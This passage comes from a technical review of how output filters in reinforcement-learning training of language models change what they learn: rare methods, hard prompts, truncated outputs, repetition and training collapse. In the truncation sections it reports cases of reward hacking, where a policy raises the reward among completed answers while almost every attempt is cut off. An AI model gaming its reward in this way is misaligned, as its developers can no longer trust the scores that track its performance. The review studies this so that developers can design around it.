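Fine-tuning on filtered samples from the original model minimises the forward KL, while reinforcement learning with a correctness reward and a penalty for drifting from the original model minimises a reverse KL. The reinforcement learning target weights each of the original model's outputs by exp(v/β), where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is the strength of the penalty. As β shrinks, this target approaches the filtered distribution. At β = 0.1, a correct answer already outweighs an equally likely wrong one by about 22,000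 to 1. Many developers set β to zero, which leaves nothing in the objective to preserve diversity.

Kruszewski and colleagues built a method, α-DPG, that moves between the two. It rewards a correct output according to

(target probability / policy probability)^(1 − α)

so a correct output that the policy has begun to neglect earns more. If the target gives an output four times the policy's probability, this factor is 2.8 at α = 0.25. At α = 0.999 it is almost exactly 1, so all correct outputs earn nearly the same, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

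The researchers tested α-DPG on a seven-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Training with GRPO and no drift penalty gave a much higher pass@1 than the original model's, but the original caught up by 16 attempts. With α = 0.25, the model had the best pass@256 of all the methods compared and still improved on the original's pass@1. GRPO and α-DPG at α = 0.999 made many medium-difficulty problems easy, but they also left many hard problems newly unsolved within 256 attempts, compared with only three at α = 0.25. On one problem the researchers examined closely, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof sixteen times.

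The results come from one base model and 200 test problems, and low values of α needed a cap on the reward to keep training stable. It is also unclear why the choice of divergence matters so much. Both versions of KL reach zero only when the model equals the target, so a perfect optimiser would find the same distribution with either. Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether the difference comes from the path training takes or from distributions the network cannot represent.

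Their argument also assumes a filter that makes no mistakes about quality. Lean's checker comes close, since it accepts valid proofs however unusual they are. If a filter rejects good outputs for being long or repetitive, those outputs are missing from the target distribution, and a better divergence would only make the model match that incomplete target more closely.

### Methods lost by chance

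A rare method can also disappear even if the filter is unbiased, because each round trains on a limited number of samples. A method that makes up 1% of the accepted distribution is absent from 100 accepted samples with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. About 300 accepted samples would give a 95% chance of including it. If each new policy exactly copied the proportions in its 100 training samples, the method would be gone after five rounds about 73% of the time. A neural network does not copy the proportions exactly, so an absent method keeps some probability, but training reinforces only the methods that appear in the samples.

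Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, worked out the corresponding risk for training on groups of attempts. Let μ be the probability of a correct attempt, τ the probability of a correct attempt by some rare method, and N the group size. The chance that a group changes the policy but contains no example of the rare method is

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

The first term is the chance that the rare method does not appear. The other two terms subtract all-correct and all-wrong groups, which produce no update. The result is the chance that a group produces an update without including the rare method. With μ = 50% and τ = 5%, it is 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. The risk is highest for medium-sized groups because very small groups often produce no update and large ones usually include the rare method. A filter increases this risk.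 If it rejects 40% of the rare method's correct attempts, the chance that a group of eight contains no accepted example of the method rises from 66% to 78%.

Such an update can make correct answers missing from the group less likely, even as the total probability of a correct answer rises. The sampled answers gain probability, and other answers lose it because probabilities must sum to 1. In a simulation with 128,000 possible outputs, 10,000 of them correct, Plyusov and colleagues found that the total rose for every group size, but medium group sizes concentrated it on far fewer correct outputs. To counter this, they multiply each group's advantages by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of correct attempts and γ sets the strength of the adjustment, so groups that mostly succeed affect the model less. On a seven-billion-parameter model with groups of eight, this raised GRPO's average pass@256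 in mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%. The adjustment weakens the updates most likely to suppress unsampled correct methods, but it cannot recover a method that was never sampled.

### Easy prompts crowd out hard ones

The formula for q applies to one prompt at a time, so it doesn't show how filtering changes the balance between prompts. If developers sample every prompt equally often, each prompt's share of the accepted data is proportional to its acceptance rate Z(x). For example, 100 attempts at a problem the policy solves 80% of the time yield about 80 accepted solutions, while 100 attempts at one it solves 5% of the time yield about five. The model then trains on about sixteen times as many solutions to the easier problem, even though the filter applied the same standard to both.

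*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this bias in MetaMathQA, a widely used set of mathematics solutions generated by GPT-3.5. The highest of five difficulty levels had the most problems in the original training set, but it supplied only 10.5% of the accepted solutions, and 51.1% of its problems had no accepted solution.

*AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) later tracked this imbalance by counting how often each question entered the training data over ten rounds of STaR on a science test. Hard questions appeared once or twice, while easy ones appeared 10 to 13 times. Averaged over six datasets, 72.4% of the questions in the least-trained quarter were still there three rounds later.

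Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, studied a model that reasons about images. Its training problems were spread fairly evenly over five difficulty levels, but the easiest level supplied 51.1% of the accepted answers and the hardest almost none. Over five rounds, problems that the model always solved took up a growing share of the data. Answers to the hardest problems shrank by 56.5%, to an average of 136 tokens, and went from the longest to the shortest. Raising the number of attempts per problem from four to 16 helped only at first, leaving the model 3.89 points better after the first round but 0.39 points worse after the fifth.

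The bias matters only if hard examples teach more than easy ones, and two recent reports suggest that they do. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) compares translation models trained on equal amounts of data that had all passed the same quality tests. Models trained only on easy examples translated 78.7% of specified terms correctly, while those trained only on hard examples translated 89.9% correctly. Training on a set with one hard example in four gave 71% of that gain. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, reports that training on strong models' solutions to easier problems lowered scores on difficult mathematics. Keeping only solutions shorter than 8,000 tokens also lowered performance substantially, while removing short solutions did no harm. A length limit can thus act as a difficulty filter.

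### Fixed quotas per prompt

The direct remedy is to set a target number of accepted outputs for each prompt and sample until the model reaches it. Tong and colleagues tried two versions. "Uniform" samples each problem until it has 40 correct solutions. "Prop2Diff" makes the target proportional to the problem's failure rate, with up to 192 solutions for the hardest problems. Both outperformed ordinary rejection sampling when each dataset had roughly 590,000 solutions.

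Collecting k accepted outputs at an acceptance rate of Z(x) takes k / Z(x) attempts on average. Forty solutions take 50 attempts at a rate of 80%, 800 at 5% and 40,000 at 0.1%. Tong and colleagues therefore capped the attempts per problem and kept the correct solutions found by then, so the hardest problems could still fall short of the quota. A problem that the policy never solves is left out of the training data. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, found that a mathematics model nearly always failed about 18% of the problems in one large dataset and almost always solved about 40%.

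Developers can also rebalance the training data without sampling more answers. Guo, Xi and colleagues either capped each problem at four accepted answers or repeated the accepted answers until every solved problem appeared equally often. With eight attempts per problem, ordinary self-training averaged 40.98% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.78% for the cap and 42.78% for repetition. Drawing new attempts at hard problems averaged 42.47%, slightly below repetition, so in this experiment the balance between problems seems to have mattered more than the variety of answers to each.

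Quotas also let in more bad reasoning. Suppose the policy solves an easy problem with sound reasoning 80% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time, and reaches the right answer to either by luck 0.5% of the time. Fewer than 1% of the accepted solutions to the easy problem are lucky, but a third of those to the hard problem are, so a quota of 40 solutions to the hard problem would include about 13 flawed ones. When Koh and colleagues favoured hard questions, correct answers with faulty reasoning rose by 9% on average. To counter this, they mixed in more easy questions while the model was weak and fewer as its accuracy improved.

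Extra attempts at hard prompts do not always help. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) examined a method that trains a model to prefer its own higher-scoring answers to its lower-scoring ones. Raising the number of attempts from five to 20 on the hardest prompts produced better preferred answers, but the trained model did not improve. The paper attributes this to the model's limited capacity. The result does not contradict *DART-Math*, because this method relies on a reward model's scores instead of an answer key, but it suggests that a quota works best where rare successes can be reliably checked.

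A quota evens out how many solutions each prompt contributes, but it doesn't change the mix of solutions within a prompt. In the two-method example, the long method would still make up only 6.25% of the 40 accepted solutions per problem, on average.

### Choosing prompts in advance or selecting on the reward

A developer who wants more hard problems in the data can choose them before generation or select trajectories afterwards, and the two methods have different statistical effects. In the first case, if prompts originally appear with frequency d(x) and the developer keeps them with weight w(x), the new frequencies are proportional to w(x) × d(x). The policy's attempts at each chosen prompt are still a fair sample of what it does on that prompt. Gholipour and colleagues explain that the model then trains on a different mix of prompts, and that a developer who knows the weights can correct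 for the change.

Filtering attempts by their reward can bias estimates of how hard a prompt is. Suppose the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, and a developer samples groups of eight attempts and keeps only the groups with at least one success. About 34% of the groups survive, and the average success rate within them is 0.05 / 0.34, or about 15%. The surviving data therefore overstate the policy's success rate about threefold. Deciding before seeing any outcomes to sample the prompt more or less often would have left the measured rate at 5%.

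The harm depends on what the selection removes. GRPO loses no reward signal when it drops a group in which all eight responses failed. PODS, a method that generates a large batch and trains on the subset whose rewards vary most, reached its peak accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast as training without this selection. Gholipour and colleagues consider discarding trajectories favourable when their advantages are near zero, and unfavourable when the selection is aggressive enough to remove informative ones.

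When prompts are chosen in advance, their weights go out of date because a prompt's difficulty changes as the policy learns. If a developer permanently removes a prompt that the policy always solves, nobody will notice when the policy forgets how to solve it. In a set of 1,163 problems of intermediate difficulty, Xu and colleagues saw 88 to 106 go from solved to unsolved during training, compared with 8 for an untrained model given the same evaluation. Some methods therefore re-estimate difficulty regularly, or give an easy prompt fewer attempts instead of none.

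## Unfinished outputs and the completeness test

A completeness test accepts a trajectory only if the policy ended it before reaching the token limit. Developers need such a limit because, as Gholipour and colleagues note, the slowest trajectories determine how long a training step takes when the update waits for all of them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open model from StepFun, describes an extreme case from training a search agent, in which about 5% of the samples used roughly 80% of the generation resources.

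The share of truncated trajectories varies widely. *PAEC* (2026) reports that about a tenth of responses were cut off by a 3,072-token limit at the start of training. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that about 40% of early responses exceeded the limit of about 8,000 tokens in the first training stage.

### What a zero reward means

A truncated trajectory usually has no final answer, so the verifier gives it the same reward as a wrong one. The text may be an endless loop or a sound proof that needed another 500 tokens. Suppose a group of four contains two correct answers, one wrong answer and one sound attempt that hit the token limit. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so under GRPO every token in the sound attempt gets an advantage of −1, the same as in the wrong answer.

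The zero does carry some information, because users also need answers that end. If truncated responses score 0, the expected reward for a prompt is

E[R] = P(finish) × E[R given finish]

The policy can raise this product by finishing more often or by giving better answers when it finishes. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* shows that the two factors moved in opposite directions during the first 100 steps. Accuracy on completed responses fell sharply, but overall training accuracy rose because the model first learned to write shorter responses and far fewer hit the limit.

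### Overlong filtering in DAPO

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, treats the penalty for truncation as noise in the reward. Its verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so good reasoning can receive −1 only because it is long. The paper's remedy, overlong filtering, masks the loss on truncated trajectories, so their tokens are neither reinforced nor discouraged.

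The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B, using 16 responses per prompt and a limit of 20,480 tokens. Adding the filter to plain GRPO raised the AIME 2024 score from 30% to 36%, and training became more stable. They added their techniques one at a time, so this gain is the filter's effect on plain GRPO, not on the finished method, which scored 50%.

The filter works less well when truncation is common. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from post-training, describes a run in which many good attempts routinely hit the length limit. Masking them discarded most of the batch, and the attempts left in each group seldom differed in reward. The reward curve went flat, and the cause wasn't visible in the loss. *What Broke & Why* reports raising the limit so that the long attempts could finish. A simple calculation shows how masking makes identical rewards more likely. If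 the policy solves a problem 20% of the time, a group of eight attempts has identical rewards about 17% of the time. If five of the eight are masked and the other three still each have a 20% chance of success, those three have identical rewards 52% of the time.

### How the filter changes the objective

Filtering can leave too little data to learn from. It can also change what training maximises, as Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) show in *EasyPPO*. They study PPO, which trains a critic alongside the policy and computes the advantage as the reward minus the critic's prediction. A developer who drops truncated trajectories must therefore decide whether to drop them only from the policy's update or also from the critic's training.

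Let s be the prompt, C the event that the trajectory finishes, P the probability of C, and R the reward. A critic trained to minimise squared error learns the average reward of the trajectories it sees. With all trajectories, that average is E[R | s]. With only the completed ones, it is

M = E[R | s, C]

The filtered policy update averages (R − V) × ∇log π(τ) over completed trajectories, where V is the critic's prediction and π(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ. To see what this update maximises, we can write M as a fraction, with the sum running over completed trajectories:

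M = Σ π(τ) R(τ) / P

Both the numerator and the denominator depend on the policy. Differentiating with the quotient rule gives

∇M = E[R ∇log π(τ) | C] − M ∇log P

The gradient of log P is itself an average over completed trajectories, ∇log P = E[∇log π(τ) | C]. Substituting it gives

∇M = E[(R − M) ∇log π(τ) | C]

This is the filtered policy update with V = M. Filtering both networks therefore maximises the reward conditional on completion, and no separate term rewards finishing.

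Suppose one policy finishes 90% of the time and averages a reward of 0.5 when it does, while another finishes 30% of the time and averages 0.8. If truncated attempts score 0, the first policy averages 0.45 overall and the second 0.24. The filtered objective is higher for the second policy because it averages only the finished attempts.

If the developer filters only the policy's update, the critic still learns from truncated trajectories and predicts E[R | s]. The update then becomes

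∇M + (M − E[R | s]) ∇log P

When completed attempts score better than the overall average, the second term pushes the policy to finish. If truncated attempts score 0, the term equals (1 − P) × M × ∇log P. Without a filter, ∇log P would have a weight of M relative to ∇M, so filtering only the policy multiplies the pressure to finish by the truncation rate. The correction is therefore weak when truncation is rare and strengthens as it becomes more common, with a tenth of the pressure remaining at 10% truncation and seven tenths at 70%.

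The derivation treats each response as a single action and assumes a perfectly accurate critic. Zhou and colleagues note that the exact identity need not hold when a critic makes a separate prediction for each token, as theirs does, so the experiments have to show whether the effect matters in practice.

### Three ways to filter the same run

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 open-ended programming problems with graded scores, in three runs that differed only in the filter. Each batch held 512 trajectories, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response, and the critic trained alone for 30 steps before the policy began to change.

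| Truncated trajectories dropped from | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither network | Reward collapsed repeatedly |
| Policy and critic | Reward among completed attempts rose, but nearly all attempts became truncated and overall reward stayed low |
| Policy only | Highest overall reward and the most stable run, with a burst of truncation and a drop in reward near step 160 |

The second run behaved as the derivation predicts, but the third did not fully fix the problem. When the researchers repeated policy-only training on the programming problems with three different starting critics, two of the three runs collapsed. On competition mathematics, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, filtering both networks again increased truncation. Filtering only the policy performed about as well as no filtering for a while, then collapsed. Its best AIME 2024 score was 60.7%, compared with 64.1% for PPO without a filter.

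The researchers attribute the remaining instability to prompts whose rewards vary widely, since these produce large, noisy updates to the critic. EasyPPO keeps the policy-only filter, gives such prompts less weight in the critic's loss, and splits each critic batch into four smaller updates to limit the effect of outliers. None of its three programming runs collapsed, and it reached 65.5% on AIME 2024. Much of the benefit thus came from changes to the critic that have little to do with filtering.

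The same drift can occur without a critic. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* compares three rules for handling truncated responses, using a seven-billion-parameter model trained with group-relative advantages and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. When the team removed truncated responses before computing the group average, accuracy among completed responses rose, but truncation increased and overall training accuracy fell. The report calls this a form of reward hacking, where the policy scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward. When truncated responses counted in the average but received no update of their own, the results fell between those of removing them fully and leaving them unmasked.

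After this stage, the team tested all three models with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, which few responses reach. The models had the same accuracy on AIME 2024, but the one trained without a mask used far fewer tokens. In a related run without a mask, the average response shrank from about 12,500 to 5,400 tokens at comparable accuracy. Later stages with higher limits improved accuracy. The team therefore kept the zero reward for truncated responses.

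This result does not necessarily contradict *DAPO*, which used a limit about two and a half times as long and started from a model with no training in long reasoning. It does weaken the case for filtering by default, because the model still learned to write longer solutions later, after the penalty had trained it to be brief.

### Replacing the zero with a predicted value

A critic offers another way to treat a truncated attempt. *Step 3.5 Flash* replaces its reward with the critic's prediction at the point where the text stops:

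reward = V(final state) if truncated, and R otherwise

Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 at the start of a problem and 0.7 when the attempt hits the limit. A zero reward would give the first token an advantage of −0.5. Using the predicted 0.7 instead gives it +0.2, because the attempt appeared to be making progress. If the prediction had fallen to 0.1, the advantage would be −0.4, so an attempt that appeared to be failing would still be penalized.

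According to *Step 3.5 Flash*, this kept training stable with up to 20% of trajectories truncated and helped most on competition-level problems, where solutions are long. However, the quality of the signal depends on the critic. If the critic overrates long, unfinished reasoning, the policy can earn reward by reaching positions the critic rates highly and never answering, which leaves no final answers to check the critic's ratings against.

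Letting some trajectories run to the end can limit this risk. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), a learned predictor stops an agent's attempt once it is confident of success or failure, and its prediction becomes the reward. One version runs four attempts in each group, a quarter of the group, to completion, so part of the training signal always comes from real outcomes. A developer using predicted values for truncated outputs could similarly let a small sample exceed the limit and compare their predicted values with the actual results.

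### Soft penalties and partial masks

*DAPO* also introduced a penalty that grows before the limit, so that the policy gets a warning. With the paper's settings, a response of n tokens receives an additional reward of

- 0, if n is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − n) / 4,096, if n is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1, if the response exceeds 20,480 tokens

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore receives a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A correct answer that barely fits within the length limit receives 0, which is better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. When the researchers added this penalty to a version that already had overlong filtering and one other change, the AIME score rose from 38% to 41%.

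*VL Norm* (2025), however, found no benefit from either overlong filtering or the soft penalty when it tested each with the full DAPO method, training a three-billion-parameter model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Filtering produced the longest responses, probably because excessive length was no longer penalized. The soft penalty produced the shortest, which the paper says limited exploration and performance.

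Other methods adjust how strongly they discourage long responses during training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes two of them. ThinkPrune gives zero reward to responses over a hard length limit and lowers that limit from round to round. LEASH strengthens its penalty when responses exceed a target length and relaxes it when they are shorter.

It is hard to know in advance how strong a length penalty should be. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained models with several length penalties at different strengths. In many settings, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. A four-billion-parameter model with a suitable penalty scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the same model trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. On AIME 2025,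 however, accuracy kept rising with length, so the penalty that helped on AIME 2024 would have hurt there.

Developers can also mask only the truncated outputs that look worth protecting. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, train coding models with a mask that applies only if a response

- reached the maximum length,
- did not give a wrong answer,
- did not end in a repeated block, judged by comparing its last 128 tokens with the 128 before them, and
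- was picked at random with a set probability.

The repetition condition matters because loops often cause truncation, and a mask that covered them would remove the penalty for looping. Masking only a random subset of eligible responses keeps some pressure on the model to finish. In the researchers' tests, masking every truncated response made performance rise quickly and then drop. The conditional mask was more stable and ended with higher performance than either full masking or no masking. Masking only 30% of eligible responses lengthened outputs about as fast as masking everything, so even a partial mask can remove much of the pressure to keep outputs short.

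### Stopping early and calling it a failure

The opposite approach ends doubtful attempts before they reach the limit and punishes them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, do this with two signals that PPO already computes. The first is the gap between the log-probability of the policy's favourite next token and that of the token it actually sampled. If the favourite had a probability of 60% and the sampled token 5%, the gap is ln(0.60 / 0.05), or about 2.5. The method normalises these gaps and keeps a running average z, which gives recent tokens the most weight. The second signal is the critic's prediction V, and generation stops when

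z > β × max(V, 0.2)

An attempt that the critic rates highly can therefore contain more surprising tokens before the rule stops it. A stopped attempt receives a reward of −1, and the multiplier β is adjusted during training with the aim of stopping 25% of attempts.

On a seven-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8,192 tokens, ESPO scored 46.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 45.3% for ordinary PPO. It also generated 22% fewer tokens during training. The one-point gain is small for a test of 30 problems, but the comparisons between versions of ESPO are more informative. Stopping attempts at random at the same rate lowered the score to 42.4%, so the choice of where to stop mattered. Removing the failure reward lowered it to 43.7%.

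To count false rejections, the researchers let attempts run to the end, recorded where the rule would have stopped them, and excluded the tokens after that point from training. On average, 2.7% of all attempts in a batch reached a correct answer after the point where the rule would have stopped them. If the rule meets its target of stopping 25% of attempts, about 11% of the stopped attempts would have succeeded, yet they receive the same reward as failed attempts.

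A constant stopping rate also becomes harder to justify as the policy improves. If 80% of attempts would succeed, a rule that stops 25% of the batch must cut off successes equal to at least 5% of the batch. Li, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that developers need to adjust the rate by hand for different models and tasks, and that the rule can miss a model that is confidently wrong, because its sampled tokens match its most probable ones and the gaps stay small.

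Wrongly stopping an attempt also affects the earlier steps. In experiments with agents that gather information over several turns, *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) found that more aggressive false stops lowered the advantages of early exploratory actions. Those actions were valuable because they led to later success, which the stop removed.

### Keeping only the shortest outputs

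Some filters also discard long outputs that did finish. *Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues, 2025) introduced Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO), which samples a larger group of responses to each problem and trains only on the shortest few. GFPO computes the mean and standard deviation of the rewards from the responses it keeps and gives the others zero advantage.

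Shrivastava and colleagues trained Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, for 100 steps on mathematics problems. They sampled up to 24 responses per problem and kept at most eight. Compared with GRPO, GFPO reduced the growth in response length by 46% to 71% across five benchmarks while maintaining accuracy. On AIME 2025, GRPO lengthened the average response from 10,900 to 14,800 tokens, so a 46% reduction in that growth gives about 13,000 tokens. Keeping six responses out of eight reduced the growth on that benchmark by only 1.8%, so most of the benefit required the extra sampling.

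Nohara and colleagues could not reproduce the effect. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and kept the eight shortest, using two models with 1.7 and 1.5 billion parameters. Responses from both models grew longer than under DAPO without a length penalty, especially late in training. The researchers suggest that the filter removed long wrong answers, which would otherwise have trained the model not to ramble.

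Suppose, for example, that the eight shortest responses in a group are all correct and the eight longest are all wrong. Ordinary GRPO gives the short ones an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, which pushes the policy towards brevity. If a filter meant to shorten outputs keeps only the short ones, their rewards are identical, so the group produces no update and that push is lost.

The hypothesis would also help explain why the original experiment succeeded. Its reward already penalised long correct answers and repetition, so it favoured brevity even among the responses that the filter kept, whereas Nohara and colleagues had turned off DAPO's length penalty. But the two experiments also used different models and training lengths, and nobody has yet tested the explanation by putting the long wrong answers back into the update and changing nothing else.

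The failure was easy to miss because GFPO seemed to produce shorter outputs than DAPO early in training. Nohara and colleagues traced this to their logging code, which measured average length after the filter had removed the longest responses. If 16 responses have lengths of 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 16,000 tokens, their average is 8,500, but the shortest eight average 4,500. The log would show a reduction of almost half before the policy had changed. A log of only completed attempts would have been just as misleading for the EasyPPO run that filtered both networks, because it would have shown reward rising while almost every attempt was cut off before finishing.

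## Repetition, empty turns and training collapse

An output can stop well before the token limit and still contain nothing worth learning. It may repeat one paragraph, turn into gibberish or end without doing anything. Developers filter such outputs mainly because they fear training collapse. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual pattern, in which a model learns well for hundreds of steps before the norm of its gradient (the size of the proposed change to its parameters) suddenly surges and its performance falls sharply.

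### How a few outputs can dominate an update

A long loop can have a large effect on training because it contains so many tokens. Suppose a batch has 15 ordinary attempts of 1,000 tokens each and one loop of 16,000. If the trainer averages the loss over all tokens, the loop gets 52% of the weight. If it averages within each attempt first, as GRPO's original formula does, the loop gets only one sixteenth. Near-identical tokens also tend to push the parameters in the same direction. A hundred equal pushes in one direction add up to 100 times the size of one, while a hundred in unrelated directions add up to only about 10 times.

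On the other hand, a loop soon becomes predictable, and predictable tokens have small gradients. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, show that the gradient for a sampled token c, measured on the model's raw scores for the next token, is proportional to

√( 1 − 2P(c) + Σⱼ P(j)² )

where P(j) is the probability of token j. If the model gives one token 99% and another 1%, this factor is 0.014 when it samples the first and 1.40 when it samples the second. About a hundred predictable tokens, all pushing the same way, would match one surprising token.

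This factor can't exceed √2, so it can't make gradients explode by itself. The trainer also multiplies each token's gradient by an importance ratio, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. The two probabilities differ because the trainer makes several updates on each batch. A token sampled at 50% probability can reach a ratio of at most 2, but one sampled at 0.001% reaches a ratio of 10 if its probability rises to 0.01%. PPO and GRPO limit the effect of high ratios only when the advantage is positive, so an unlikely token in a failed attempt can produce a very large gradient.

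Xue and colleagues also cap the gradient norm at 1, but a cap limits the size of an update without changing its direction. If one bad attempt contributes a gradient of norm 50 and the rest of the batch contributes 0.5, the cap shrinks the rest's contribution to about 0.01. The model then takes a normal-sized step determined almost entirely by the bad attempt.

### How a bad turn affects the turns around it

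An agent reads its own earlier turns and the output of its tools before writing the next turn. Xue and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing Python, reading the result and continuing. Training was smooth when the model had one turn, but with several turns the gradient spiked repeatedly and performance collapsed.

The researchers' explanation starts with the tool output, which can differ greatly from the text the model saw in pretraining. The trainer excludes those tokens from the loss, but they still influence what the model writes next. In one attempt the researchers plotted, the model's own tokens had high probabilities in the first turn. Stretches of low-probability tokens appeared in the second and third turns, and the fourth was nonsense.

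In another example, a geometry problem about circles inside a triangle, the model's program printed a fraction with a sixteen-digit numerator. The model wrote that its calculation was too complex and tried to simplify it, but produced no further program or answer. Its text then broke down into phrases such as "verifying circles top-height Even scan".

A late failure also affects how training treats the earlier turns, because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split this advantage into the effect of the turn itself, the effect of the situation the agent was already in, and the luck of what followed. Suppose attempts at a problem succeed 40% of the time. One attempt starts well and reaches a point where its chance of success is 80%, and the next turn raises that to 90%. If the attempt later fails, the advantage before scaling is

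(0 − 0.9) + 0.1 + (0.8 − 0.4) = −0.4

The turn raised the chance of success by 0.1, but the update makes the policy less likely to produce that turn again. Xue and colleagues argue that such penalties teach the policy to avoid taking multiple turns.

### SimpleTIR's void-turn rule

Xue and colleagues define a void turn as one that contains neither a complete code block nor a final answer. Typical causes are half-written code, repetitive text and a response that ends too early. If any turn in an attempt is void, their method, SimpleTIR, masks the loss on the entire attempt.

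Masking only the void turn would block its large gradients, but the good turns before it would keep their negative advantage. Masking every turn protects those earlier turns too, but it also removes any penalty for producing void turns, much as masking truncated outputs removes the pressure to finish. The filter did not eliminate void turns, since the circles example came from a model that Xue and colleagues had trained with it.

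The rule would also discard an attempt that recovers from a void turn and reaches the right answer. For example, a model might see an impossible result, spend a turn working out what went wrong, and write a better program in the next. Xue and colleagues say void turns are rare in successful attempts, which would keep this loss small.

SimpleTIR's rule checks the form of a turn, not its usefulness. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes void turns as responses that do not advance the task, but a turn with a complete but useless program passes the rule, even if the agent has already run the same program five times.

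The researchers compared the rule with several alternatives on a seven-billion-parameter model. Each score is the best its method reached within 1,000 gradient steps.

| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask attempts with void turns | 50.5% | 88.4% |
| No filter | 20.8% | 73.1% |
| Mask the least likely tokens | 23.3% | 72.8% |
| Mask tokens with the highest importance ratios | 26.3% | 75.0% |
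| Stop at a void turn, but train on the attempt | 26.1% | 77.3% |

The last row comes closest to isolating the effect of the mask. Both methods identify void turns in the same way, but only SimpleTIR excludes the affected attempts from the update. It scores 24.4 points higher on AIME, so cutting off the gibberish was not enough. The results for the two token filters are harder to interpret because the filters differ from SimpleTIR both in what they look for and in how much of an attempt they remove.

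SimpleTIR's headline score of 50.5% also comes from a recipe that raised the limits on tokens and turns once response length levelled off, a stage that an unstable run may never reach. This difference probably explains little of the gap, since extra turns did not clearly improve the AIME score. The ablation gives one score per method, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs. Xue and colleagues also used the filter to train a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 59.9%, but they ran the ablations only on the smaller model.

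The rule may also be hard to use elsewhere. Li, Cao and colleagues object that the rule depends on code execution, does not transfer easily to web search, and discards a significant amount of data. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents, defines a "void turn" differently, as an attempt that fails only because it hit the token or turn limit. That definition does not cover malformed tool calls, and the paper reports that a four-billion-parameter model often collapsed into producing them after about 40 steps.

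### Collapse despite the filter

Li, Xu and colleagues later tested SimpleTIR in a similar mathematics setting, again with a seven-billion-parameter model. It peaked at 37.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 27.6% for GRPO, so the filter helped again, but by 10 points instead of 30. It eventually collapsed too, but later than the other baselines. The two papers share several authors, so this is not a fully independent replication.

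The experiment also weakens one part of the original explanation. Training still collapsed even though the researchers made only one update per batch, so the policy did not change between sampling and training and the importance ratios were 1. They attribute the collapse to noise, because when the only reward comes at the end, the same uncertain outcome scales every token in a long attempt.

Their remedy keeps every attempt and changes the baseline used to compute advantages. At each token position, the baseline is the group's average reward, weighted toward attempts with larger accumulated gradients. For example, a failed attempt with reward 0 might have an accumulated squared gradient of 30, and a successful one with reward 1 might have 10. The plain average is 0.5, but the weighted baseline is 10 / 40 = 0.25. The failed attempt's advantage is then −0.25 instead of −0.5, which halves its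 influence without discarding it. This approach peaked at 41.5% on AIME 2024, which suggests that filtering is not the only way to limit the damage.

Another possible cause is that developers often generate text with one program and train with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Speed Kills Stability* that this mismatch starts a vicious cycle, which is especially severe in reasoning and agent training. *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation* (2026) used SimpleTIR's code and masked void turns. Even with a common correction that masks samples with extreme ratios, the mismatch got out of control and the reward levelled off early. *Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that smaller updates can suppress the mismatch, and warns that masking or clipping extreme samples can still end in collapse during long runs.

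### POLO's filter and exploding response length

A filter can prevent repetitive output without testing for repetition. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *POLO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to improve candidate drug molecules over up to five turns, with a score after each change. Their filter has two stages:

- Of all the starting molecules, keep the half whose attempts vary most in total reward.
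- For each of these molecules, drop the quarter of attempts with the lowest total reward.

The model trains on 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5% of attempts. Without the filter, the average response suddenly grew from about 1,000 tokens to more than 2,500 after about step 35, as the model began to produce repetitive, meaningless text. The model did not recover with further training. With the filter, responses stayed between about 800 and 1,000 tokens.

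The second stage probably removes many loops, because an attempt that fails to produce a valid molecule loses 0.5 points. But the comparison tests both stages together, and the filtered run also trained on far less data. If the batch size for each update stayed the same, the filtered run made fewer updates per step, which could have delayed a collapse. Training on a random 37.5% of attempts would have separated the effect of filtering from the effect of training on less data. The evidence is one pair of curves for one small model over 100 steps.

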